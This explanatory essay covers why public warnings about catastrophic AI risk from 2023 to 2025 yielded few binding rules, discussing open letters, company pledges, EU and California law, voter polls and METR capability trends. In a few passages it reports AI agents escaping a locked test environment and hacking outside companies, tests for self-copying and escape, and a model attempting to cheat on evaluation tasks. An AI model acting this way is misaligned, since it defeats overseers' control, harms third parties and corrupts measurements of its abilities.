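# Why warnings about AI danger did not become binding rules, 2023 to 2025

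## The warnings of 2023 to 2025 and what makes a rule binding

Between March 2023 and October 2025, scientists, heads of AI companies and some of their staff warned publicly that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Some wanted developers to stop training new systems, while others wanted a licensing agency or protection for employees who speak out. Governments responded mainly with joint declarations and promises obtained from the companies. A few, chiefly the European Union, China and the state of California, also passed laws that apply to the companies building the most capable systems. No government ordered a pause or required developers to get a licence before training a model.

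The warnings concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union listed the feared harms in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They were most worried about misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, disinformation, and losing control of systems that don't behave as people intend. They thought "serious, even catastrophic, harm" possible, and said the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

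Which models count as "most capable of its time" changes as models improve, and a law needs a criterion that a company can measure before training starts. Legislators have therefore often used a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations in training (FLOP) above which a rule applies. A common approximation multiplies six by the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and by the number of text fragments it processes in training (tokens). A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore use about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26.

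### Five warnings

The earliest of the five was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within a week, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later reached 31,810. They called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors", though Fortune noted that the signatories did not explain how anyone would verify it. If the labs would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

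The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes a narrower request than the one the letter is known for. The organisers stressed that they were not asking for a ban on AI research or on products already on the market. Labs were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing them. The signatories also asked governments for a long list of measures, including new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm, but set no dates for them.

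Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more specific about enforcement. At a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which two or three reforms they would make. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He wanted safety standards under which a model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release, including tests of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He also wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

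Senator Mazie Hirono told Altman that she could not picture a licensing scheme for so broad a technology. He replied that he meant it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can), which he said might take a long time, and not for what models could do in 2023. A licence that begins at some unspecified future capability places little burden on a company when it asks for one. Among the other witnesses, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher, proposed a safety review like the one for new medicines, while Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman returned to the Senate two years later and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

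On 30 May 2023, two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the shortest of the warnings. Nearly all of its text is the declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. Other signatories included professors at Chinese universities and Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US Congress.

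The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for no particular action, and its organisers had not intended it to. Its stated purpose was to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others shared the concern. Its brevity probably also made the list of signatories possible, since any concrete demand would have been aimed first at the chief executives who signed.

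A year later the warning came from inside the companies, and it was about information. On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, six of them anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial retaliation for it;
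- an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- a culture in which staff may raise concerns openly, trade secrets aside;
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the employees' letter. The employees wrote that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". An employee who saw a company take a reckless but lawful risk therefore had little protection. They made no demands of any legislature.

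The last of the five, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, went furthest. It was dated 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety covered the statement in its newsletter. The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice and retired admiral Mike Mullen.

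Russell, who signed the call for a prohibition, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Either reading leaves a legislator with the same problem, because the signatories did not settle who would judge whether a consensus exists or how to measure public support.

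The table sets out what each warning offered to someone who wanted to turn it into law.

| Warning | Actor | Duty | Enforcer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | "Governments", if labs refuse; no body named | Immediately |
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Developers above a capability level, not specified | Hold a licence, pass safety tests, submit to audits | A new federal agency | None |
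| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | None | None | None |
| Right to warn, June 2024 | Advanced AI companies | Follow four principles on criticism and disclosure | None | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None named; in effect, all developers | Do not develop superintelligence | None | None; two conditions for lifting the ban |

Only Altman described an enforcer with powers, and only the pause letter had a start date. This vagueness may have made the warnings easier to applaud and then ignore, but its importance is limited, because open letters are not draft bills and legislators had more detailed proposals almost from the beginning. The Future of Life Institute published a set of policy recommendations on 12 April 2023, three weeks after its letter. By September, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), it was asking for registration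 of large concentrations of computing power, an audit process, and licences only for developers who proved their systems safe.

### What developers did after the pause letter

No leading developer announced a pause in response to the letter. Six months later, Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". After a year, Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, who had organised the letter, concluded in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. Musk, the best-known signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

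In April 2023 Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to Gizmodo. If so, OpenAI may for a while have been doing roughly what the letter's signatories wanted, since they objected only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. But Altman was correcting an earlier draft of the letter, which he called "sort of silly", rather than making a concession, and he offered no end date and no way to check. Gaps between training runs are also normal in the business. By late May 2024 OpenAI had announced that it was training its next frontier model, according to VentureBeat.

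Axios credited the letter with making deep fears about AI respectable, and noted that afterwards opinion polls showed public worry, the White House obtained safety promises from technology companies, and regulators from Europe to China hurried to finish their rules. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, since ChatGPT was alarming people at the same time. Marcus, who had signed the letter, was unimpressed six months later, saying "No new laws have passed." He was right about the United States and the European Union, but China's rules for generative AI services had taken effect five weeks earlier.

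A leading developer did eventually pause training for safety reasons, but only after an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. They said that no lab can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", a problem the organisers of 2023 had already encountered.

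### The four parts of a binding rule

Much of what governments and companies produced in response to the warnings resembled regulation but was not binding. A binding rule imposes a legal duty on a named class of actors, gives somebody the power to check whether they comply, and sets a penalty for breaches. If any of these elements is missing, compliance depends on goodwill.

The Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at a summit in England in November 2023, has almost none of the features that make a rule binding. The governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. A court could not apply the category "all relevant actors", encouragement creates no duty, and the text provides for no monitor or penalty.

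Company pledges are a harder case because some of them are precise. They are voluntary commitments, which are promises made to a government or the public that carry no legal penalty if the company breaks them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies had made such promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them.

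The Seoul text makes a clear promise and names the companies, but it lets each company set its own thresholds, with outside advice "as appropriate", and judge for itself whether a model has crossed them. A company may change its approach if it explains why in public, and no one can fine it for breaking the promise. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and nothing in the Seoul text gave a government the means to stop them.

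Companies and officials presented such pledges as a temporary substitute for law. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), the companies said they intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations had taken effect in the United States by the end of 2025.

A statute can impose nearly the same duty and add the missing parts. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law therefore meets all four parts of the test. The rule is still not strict, because developers choose most of what goes into the framework, and the maximum fine for one violation is only 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company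 with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the main duties begin.

On a strict reading, no rule aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models had all four parts working by 31 December 2025, though two of the most important were within months of it. Since August 2023, China had required companies offering generative AI to the public to pass security assessments and register with the authorities, but these rules mostly concerned content. The European Union's AI Act had imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many tasks and be built into many products) since August 2025, with heavier duties for models trained using more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. California's SB 53 had been enacted, but its duties did not begin until 1 January 2026. The United States had no federal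 safety law for frontier models. An executive order of October 2023 had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

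## Why expert disagreement and low voter priority weakened the case for legislation

Legislators who had heard the warnings of 2023 had two ordinary reasons not to act on them. Other eminent researchers thought the warnings were wrong, and hardly any constituents would vote on the issue. Neither reason is enough to stop a law, since the European Union passed its AI Act despite both, but they lowered the political risk of doing nothing.

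### The argument for acting before harm is proved

Safety laws usually follow accidents. The US Congress first required drug companies to show that a medicine was safe before selling it in 1938, a year after a liquid drug made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than a hundred people. People who wanted early rules for frontier models were asking legislators to act without the accident. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors made the case in the journal *Science* in May 2024, under the title *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

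1. Developers may soon build systems that could help someone kill a very large number of people, or that people cannot control.
2. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and tests afterwards can miss some.
3. Some of the resulting harms would be permanent. A developer cannot recall a model that strangers have already downloaded.
4. Laws take years to write and bring into force.
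5. A legislature that waits for proof of harm will therefore probably act too late.
6. A moderate rule costs far less than the harm it might prevent, even if that harm is unlikely.

The case for legislation depends partly on how likely the harm is. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or to a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Most of the researchers invited did not reply. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that governments should not base policy on such numbers, because there is no record of similar events to check them against. They are probably right that the 5 per cent figure is not a measurement, but their objection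 applies equally to confident claims that the risk is close to zero.

### Objections from inside the field

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the dangerous systems were too far off to regulate. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, so legislators could not easily dismiss him as an outsider. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that the debate about existential risk was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He later compared making AI safety rules to trying to regulate jet airliners in 1925.

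The comparison with aviation works if AI progresses slowly. Aviation regulators had decades of smaller crashes to learn from before the first jet airliner flew, and anyone who expects AI to improve that gradually has good reason to wait. LeCun's opponents expected much faster progress. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies supports their view, though the incident was far from a catastrophe.

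Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, argued in 2024 that rules should apply to applications of AI rather than to the underlying technology, because safety is a property of the application. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and nobody expects its maker to guarantee that it will never be used in a bomb. Regulating applications makes sense for medical software or credit scoring. It works less well for the dangers in the warnings, because someone planning to release a pathogen would not report that plan to a regulator, and the model's developer may be the last company in the chain that a regulator can reach.

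Both men also defended open models, whose developers publish the files so that anyone can download, run and alter them. After publishing a model, a developer cannot monitor its users or switch it off, so a law that required either would in effect prohibit publication. Many small firms build on open models, and the fixed cost of audits and lawyers would burden them more than it would Google. Ng told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to get laws that would hurt open-source competitors.

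Supporters of regulation answered that a compute threshold spares nearly every small firm, because few can afford training runs that large. This addressed the concern about start-ups but not the one about open models. In July 2024 Meta published a model above the European Union's threshold, the kind of release that worried people who feared permanent harm. The two sides wanted incompatible things on open models, so no drafting could have satisfied both.

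Other critics wanted regulation but thought the warnings were about the wrong harms. Within days of the pause letter's publication, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers accused its signatories of dwelling on an imagined future while companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission and flooding the public with synthetic media. They asked for rules that would make companies document their training data and disclose when content is artificial. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wanted companies to have to show that their systems do no harm, which is close to what the people worried about catastrophe were asking for.

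The two camps might have made a strong coalition, but alliances of this kind drew criticism. Safety advocates sometimes backed testing requirements that the leading developers also favoured, and opponents then called the proposals regulatory capture, meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. According to Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, much of civil society directed its criticism at the advocates as a result. When the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, the California safety bill that failed in 2024, critics could portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI down for the union's own benefit.

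Leicht, a policy specialist who accepts that the risks are real, thinks advocates tried to regulate too soon. To justify strict rules on systems that did not exist yet, they had to describe vividly what those systems might do. They usually hedged carefully in writing, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage. If the dire scenarios don't happen when predicted, officials may disbelieve later, better-founded warnings. An early rule also creates paperwork immediately, while its benefits come later and few people notice them.

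Leicht's example is biological weapons. Advocacy left some decision-makers thinking the danger was much more urgent than the evidence justified. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reported that teams planning a mock biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage. According to Leicht, advocates who had relied on the scenario lost credibility. But by May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model would give such help, so the forecasts now look more premature than wrong.

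Leicht would have used the first years to build government AI safety institutes, which meet less resistance than binding rules and can advise with authority once the risks are concrete. These institutes proved fragile too. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its counterpart into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Leicht also expected the coalition that had fought SB 1047 to be more effective next time, but California passed SB 53, a narrower law, nine months after he wrote. He concedes that his argument is less persuasive if AI can become dangerous suddenly, without smaller disasters first.

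The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by about a hundred experts and chaired by Bengio, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on thin evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a rapid advance may leave society unprepared or make protection impossible. The report did not recommend either course, so both sides could cite it. It described partial solutions, such as measures that take effect only when tests find a particular dangerous ability, and requirements that developers supply evidence of safety before release. Legislatures can also pass rules meant mainly to produce evidence, such as duties to test models and report accidents. Such rules impose little burden if the warnings are wrong, though they would do less than a licensing requirement if the warnings are right.

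Specialists disagreed less about regulation itself than these quarrels suggest. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts in the United States whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-six per cent chose "not far enough". But legislators do not base their votes on surveys of experts. They hear from a few famous people, and they could cite a Turing Award winner for or against regulating frontier models.

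### Support without priority

The public gave Pew almost the same answer. Of the 5,410 adults it surveyed in August 2024, 58 per cent worried that regulation would not go far enough and 21 per cent worried that it would go too far. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose faster development. Many people had heard the gravest warnings and found them plausible. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in May 2023, 61 per cent agreed that AI could threaten civilisation.

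AI seems to have carried little weight in people's votes. Before the 2024 presidential election, Pew asked more than 8,000 registered voters how important each of ten issues was to their vote. The economy came first, with 81 per cent calling it very important. AI was not on the list, so the poll can't show how voters would have ranked it, but the omission suggests that Pew expected it to matter little to them. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in these years about 1 per cent or fewer gave an answer about computers or technology.

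A large majority can be easy to ignore when few voters would change their vote over the issue. Suppose that 80 per cent of voters want a rule and 9 per cent do not, as in Gallup's poll, and that one in a hundred on each side would change their vote because of it. A legislator who blocks the rule loses 0.8 per cent of the electorate and gains about 0.1 per cent. That could decide a very close race, but in most seats it would not change the result, and one large employer or donor on the other side can outweigh it. The poll questions were also about "rules" in general, with no bill, cost or enforcer specified, so a legislator could satisfy most of that 80 per cent with a law against fake videos.

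In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem tends to rise and fall. A problem exists for some time before the public notices it. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem. People gradually realise what they would have to give up to solve it, interest declines, and another issue takes its place. ChatGPT and the open letters caused the alarm about AI. People saw what they might have to give up when companies and economists began to describe how strict rules might slow growth, and by then millions were using ChatGPT. Downs added that institutions created during the alarm usually outlive it, which helps explain why advocates were in a hurry.

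In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon explained why even a problem with public attention may produce no law. In his account, three things have to coincide: a problem that officials recognise, a worked-out proposal, and a favourable political mood. When they do, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and people who have been promoting a proposal try to attach it to the current problem.

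Low voter priority seems to matter most where legislators have no bill ready. The European Commission had published its draft AI Act in April 2021, so when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, European legislators could add a chapter on general-purpose models to a bill already under negotiation. Congress had nothing comparable to amend. There is little sign that AI decided many votes in Europe either, and European experts were as divided as American ones. Low voter priority mattered least in China, where the government does not depend on competitive elections.

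### What voters meant in November 2026

By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AI had become an election issue in the United States. The figure that most people quoted afterwards came from an NBC News exit poll, in which 56 per cent of voters called one issue a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Accounts differ about whether that issue included AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as "AI and data centers". Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes it as data centers alone, with 23 per cent of voters calling them crucial and 33 per cent major.

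The second version is probably closer to what voters were asked. NBC and CBS were among seven media organisations that commissioned a joint survey of about 80,000 voters from the polling firm SSRS. Both the Associated Press's account of that survey, Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) use the phrase "AI data centers" for the item. If voters saw those words, someone furious about an electricity bill and someone afraid of losing control of AI would have given the same answer. A voter who feared the technology but had no objection to the buildings might well have said that the issue did not matter.

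Other polls put AI much lower. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Mills (2026) reported his figure in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* but gave neither the sample nor the question wording. In October, 44 per cent of registered voters had called AI very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). An Emerson poll from September, however, placed AI regulation among the most important factors, alongside the Iran war and jobs, according to Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026).

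| Poll | What voters judged | Result for AI or data centers | Result for leading issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election (Mills) | What drove their vote | 1%, last place | Not reported |
| SSRS voter poll, October to November (Nazzaro and Frazin; Boston 25 News) | How much each of several factors mattered | 23% crucial, 33% major | About half called the cost of living and corruption crucial |
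| Pew, October (Pew Research Center) | Whether each of 16 issues was very important | 44%, 11th place | Economy 84% |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the question was asked. People who rate issues one at a time can call them all important, but people who must name what moved them usually name the economy. For a legislator judging the electoral risk of a vote, the 1 per cent may be too low and the 56 per cent is certainly too high. The 23 per cent who said "crucial" are perhaps the best indication, a large share for a subject that Pew had left off its list two years earlier. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. The old pattern of strong support and low priority persisted, though it had weakened.

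Data centers account for most of the change. In spring 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one built nearby, and 48 per cent of Americans were strongly opposed (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). On election day, according to Mills, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. A town can refuse a building permit but has no say in how a company trains a model, so the ballot let people act on their complaints about data centers but not on those about AI training.

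Opponents of data centers gave mostly local reasons. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents explained their views in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common reason, at 28 per cent, followed by quality of life at 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent mentioned utility bills, and 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, including one respondent who wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale deployment. This distrust is the closest any of these answers comes to the warnings of 2023, although most distrust of an industry has nothing to do with extinction.

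Opposition to data centers may still have reflected broader concerns about AI. CBS News reported that most voters in the exit poll thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a local data center, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. The fears behind this were often about work. Gallup found that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). At the webinar Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was slipping out of their control.

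Downs expected concern about pollution to fade slowly because people could see it and could blame a small number of rich companies for it. Data centers appeal as an issue for the same reasons. People can't yet see the harm from a future model that helps someone make a virus, or blame a company for it, at least until that happens.

Some politicians have begun to join the subjects of data centers and AI risk, in the way Kingdon described. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan with a campaign against local data centers and also called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) inferred from the exit poll that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. That is a fair reading for data centers, but for catastrophic risk it goes beyond what voters were asked. Voters were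 also split on which party would handle AI better. Six days after the election, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits and on protecting electricity customers from data centers' costs, while the main House bill on frontier models was still being rewritten.

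## How slowly laws were made compared with how fast AI changed

Legislators who wanted rules for frontier models had to write them while the models kept changing. Legal scholars call the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it the pacing problem. In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) attribute it partly to developers understanding their systems far better than regulators do, and to many agencies lacking the expertise to audit them. A system's risk also depends on how people use it. A customer-service chatbot is fairly harmless until people start asking it for mental health advice, and by then its legal category may be wrong.

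Acting sooner is also difficult, for a reason the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can easily change how it develops but knows too little about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. For example, American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and when the government set out to remove it in the 1970s, refineries and car engines depended on lead. The phase-out for road vehicles lasted until 1996.

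In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) argues that most new technology should be left to existing law because legislators understand too little about it early on. Dickinson traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which legislatures repeatedly act before it is clear what questions the law needs to answer. Courts can already apply the law of fraud, defamation and negligence to AI, one case at a time. This is a good argument where a court can compensate the victim and later judges can learn from the case. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and no developer could pay the damages for a pandemic.

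### The delay in months and in doublings

A rule becomes binding when someone can enforce it, so the table shows the months until that date, not just until the law passed.

| Stage | European Union | Months elapsed | California | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | Draft AI Act, April 2021 | 0 | SB 1047, February 2024 | 0 |
| Law completed | AI Act in force, August 2024 | 39 | SB 53 signed, September 2025 | 20 |
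| Duties on developers begin | August 2025 | 51 | January 2026 | 23 |
| Fines possible | August 2026 | 63 | January 2026 | 23 |

California's count starts when the earlier, failed bill was introduced, because SB 53 took over part of that bill's purpose. Counting from SB 53's own introduction in January 2025 would give 12 months.

The best-known measure of how fast AI has advanced comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what models can do without human help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a one-in-two chance of completing. To estimate it, METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. A two-hour horizon therefore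 indicates how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks. GPT-4, which the pause letter had used as its limit, had an estimated horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 32 months later, in November 2025, had one of five hours and twenty minutes, roughly ninety times as long. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. From 2023 onward it doubled every 131 days.

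Training compute has grown at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

If a quantity doubles every d months, then during a delay of T months it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(T/d)

With a doubling time d of seven months, Europe's 63 months contain nine doublings, a factor of 512. California's 23 months contain about 3.3 doublings, a factor of nearly ten. The next table repeats the calculation for the other estimates.

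| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in 23 months | Growth in 63 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, 2019 to 2025, rounded (METR) | 7 months | 10-fold | 500-fold |
| Task length, 2019 to 2025, unrounded (METR) | 196 days | 12-fold | 880-fold |
| Task length since 2023 (METR) | 131 days | 41-fold | Delay began before 2023 |
| Training compute since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | 21-fold | 4,400-fold |

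The doubling time is in the exponent, so small errors in it change the result a lot. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version. That is reassuring about the trend, but shortening the doubling time by 10 per cent, from 7 months to 6.3, doubles the European result.

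The formula also assumes a constant pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR researchers found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores, mostly because AI helped with the research. If growth in task length sped up by as much, tasks would become about 75 times as long during a 23-month delay, instead of ten times. Outsiders can't check much of this finding because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported.

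### What 500-fold growth does not mean

A model that can complete tasks 500 times as long isn't 500 times as capable or dangerous. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for AI ability with equal steps, like degrees for temperature. Without one, growth in a measurement such as task length is weak evidence of how much ability has grown. METR's tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are also less messy than most work and can be scored automatically.

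Evidence from real work suggests a lower level of ability than METR's time horizons do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do on real research, and that the gap is widening. METR's researchers found a similar shortfall in judgment. When they asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

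The newest models are also too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if the model's attempts to cheat count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential trend continued on some capabilities.

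More fundamentally, the growth factor does not measure how outdated a law is, because growth makes a rule obsolete only if the rule depends on something that is growing or on an assumption about what AI is for. A duty to report serious accidents, for example, works equally well for a model that can handle five-minute tasks and one that can handle five-day tasks.

### How the rules went out of date

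The first draft of the AI Act rested on such an assumption. It sorted AI systems by intended use, with a few prohibited outright and heavy duties for others, such as software that screens job applicants. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later and had no particular intended use, so legislators had to add the chapter on general-purpose models. Currie and colleagues therefore have the order of events backwards when they write that generative AI spurred the Act and cite it as an example of regulation that only reacts to events. The European Commission had started early and guessed wrong about what it would need to regulate, which is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. Counting from ChatGPT's release instead of the first draft cuts the delay to 44 months and the growth in task length to about 80-fold.

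Compute thresholds go out of date more predictably. When European negotiators settled on 10^25 operations in December 2023, only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini Ultra were thought to exceed it. By June 2025 more than 30 models did, according to Longterm Wiki, which cites Epoch AI's database. California set its threshold ten times higher, but at the rate Epoch AI gives, training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, before Newsom signed California's law. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the law's threshold.

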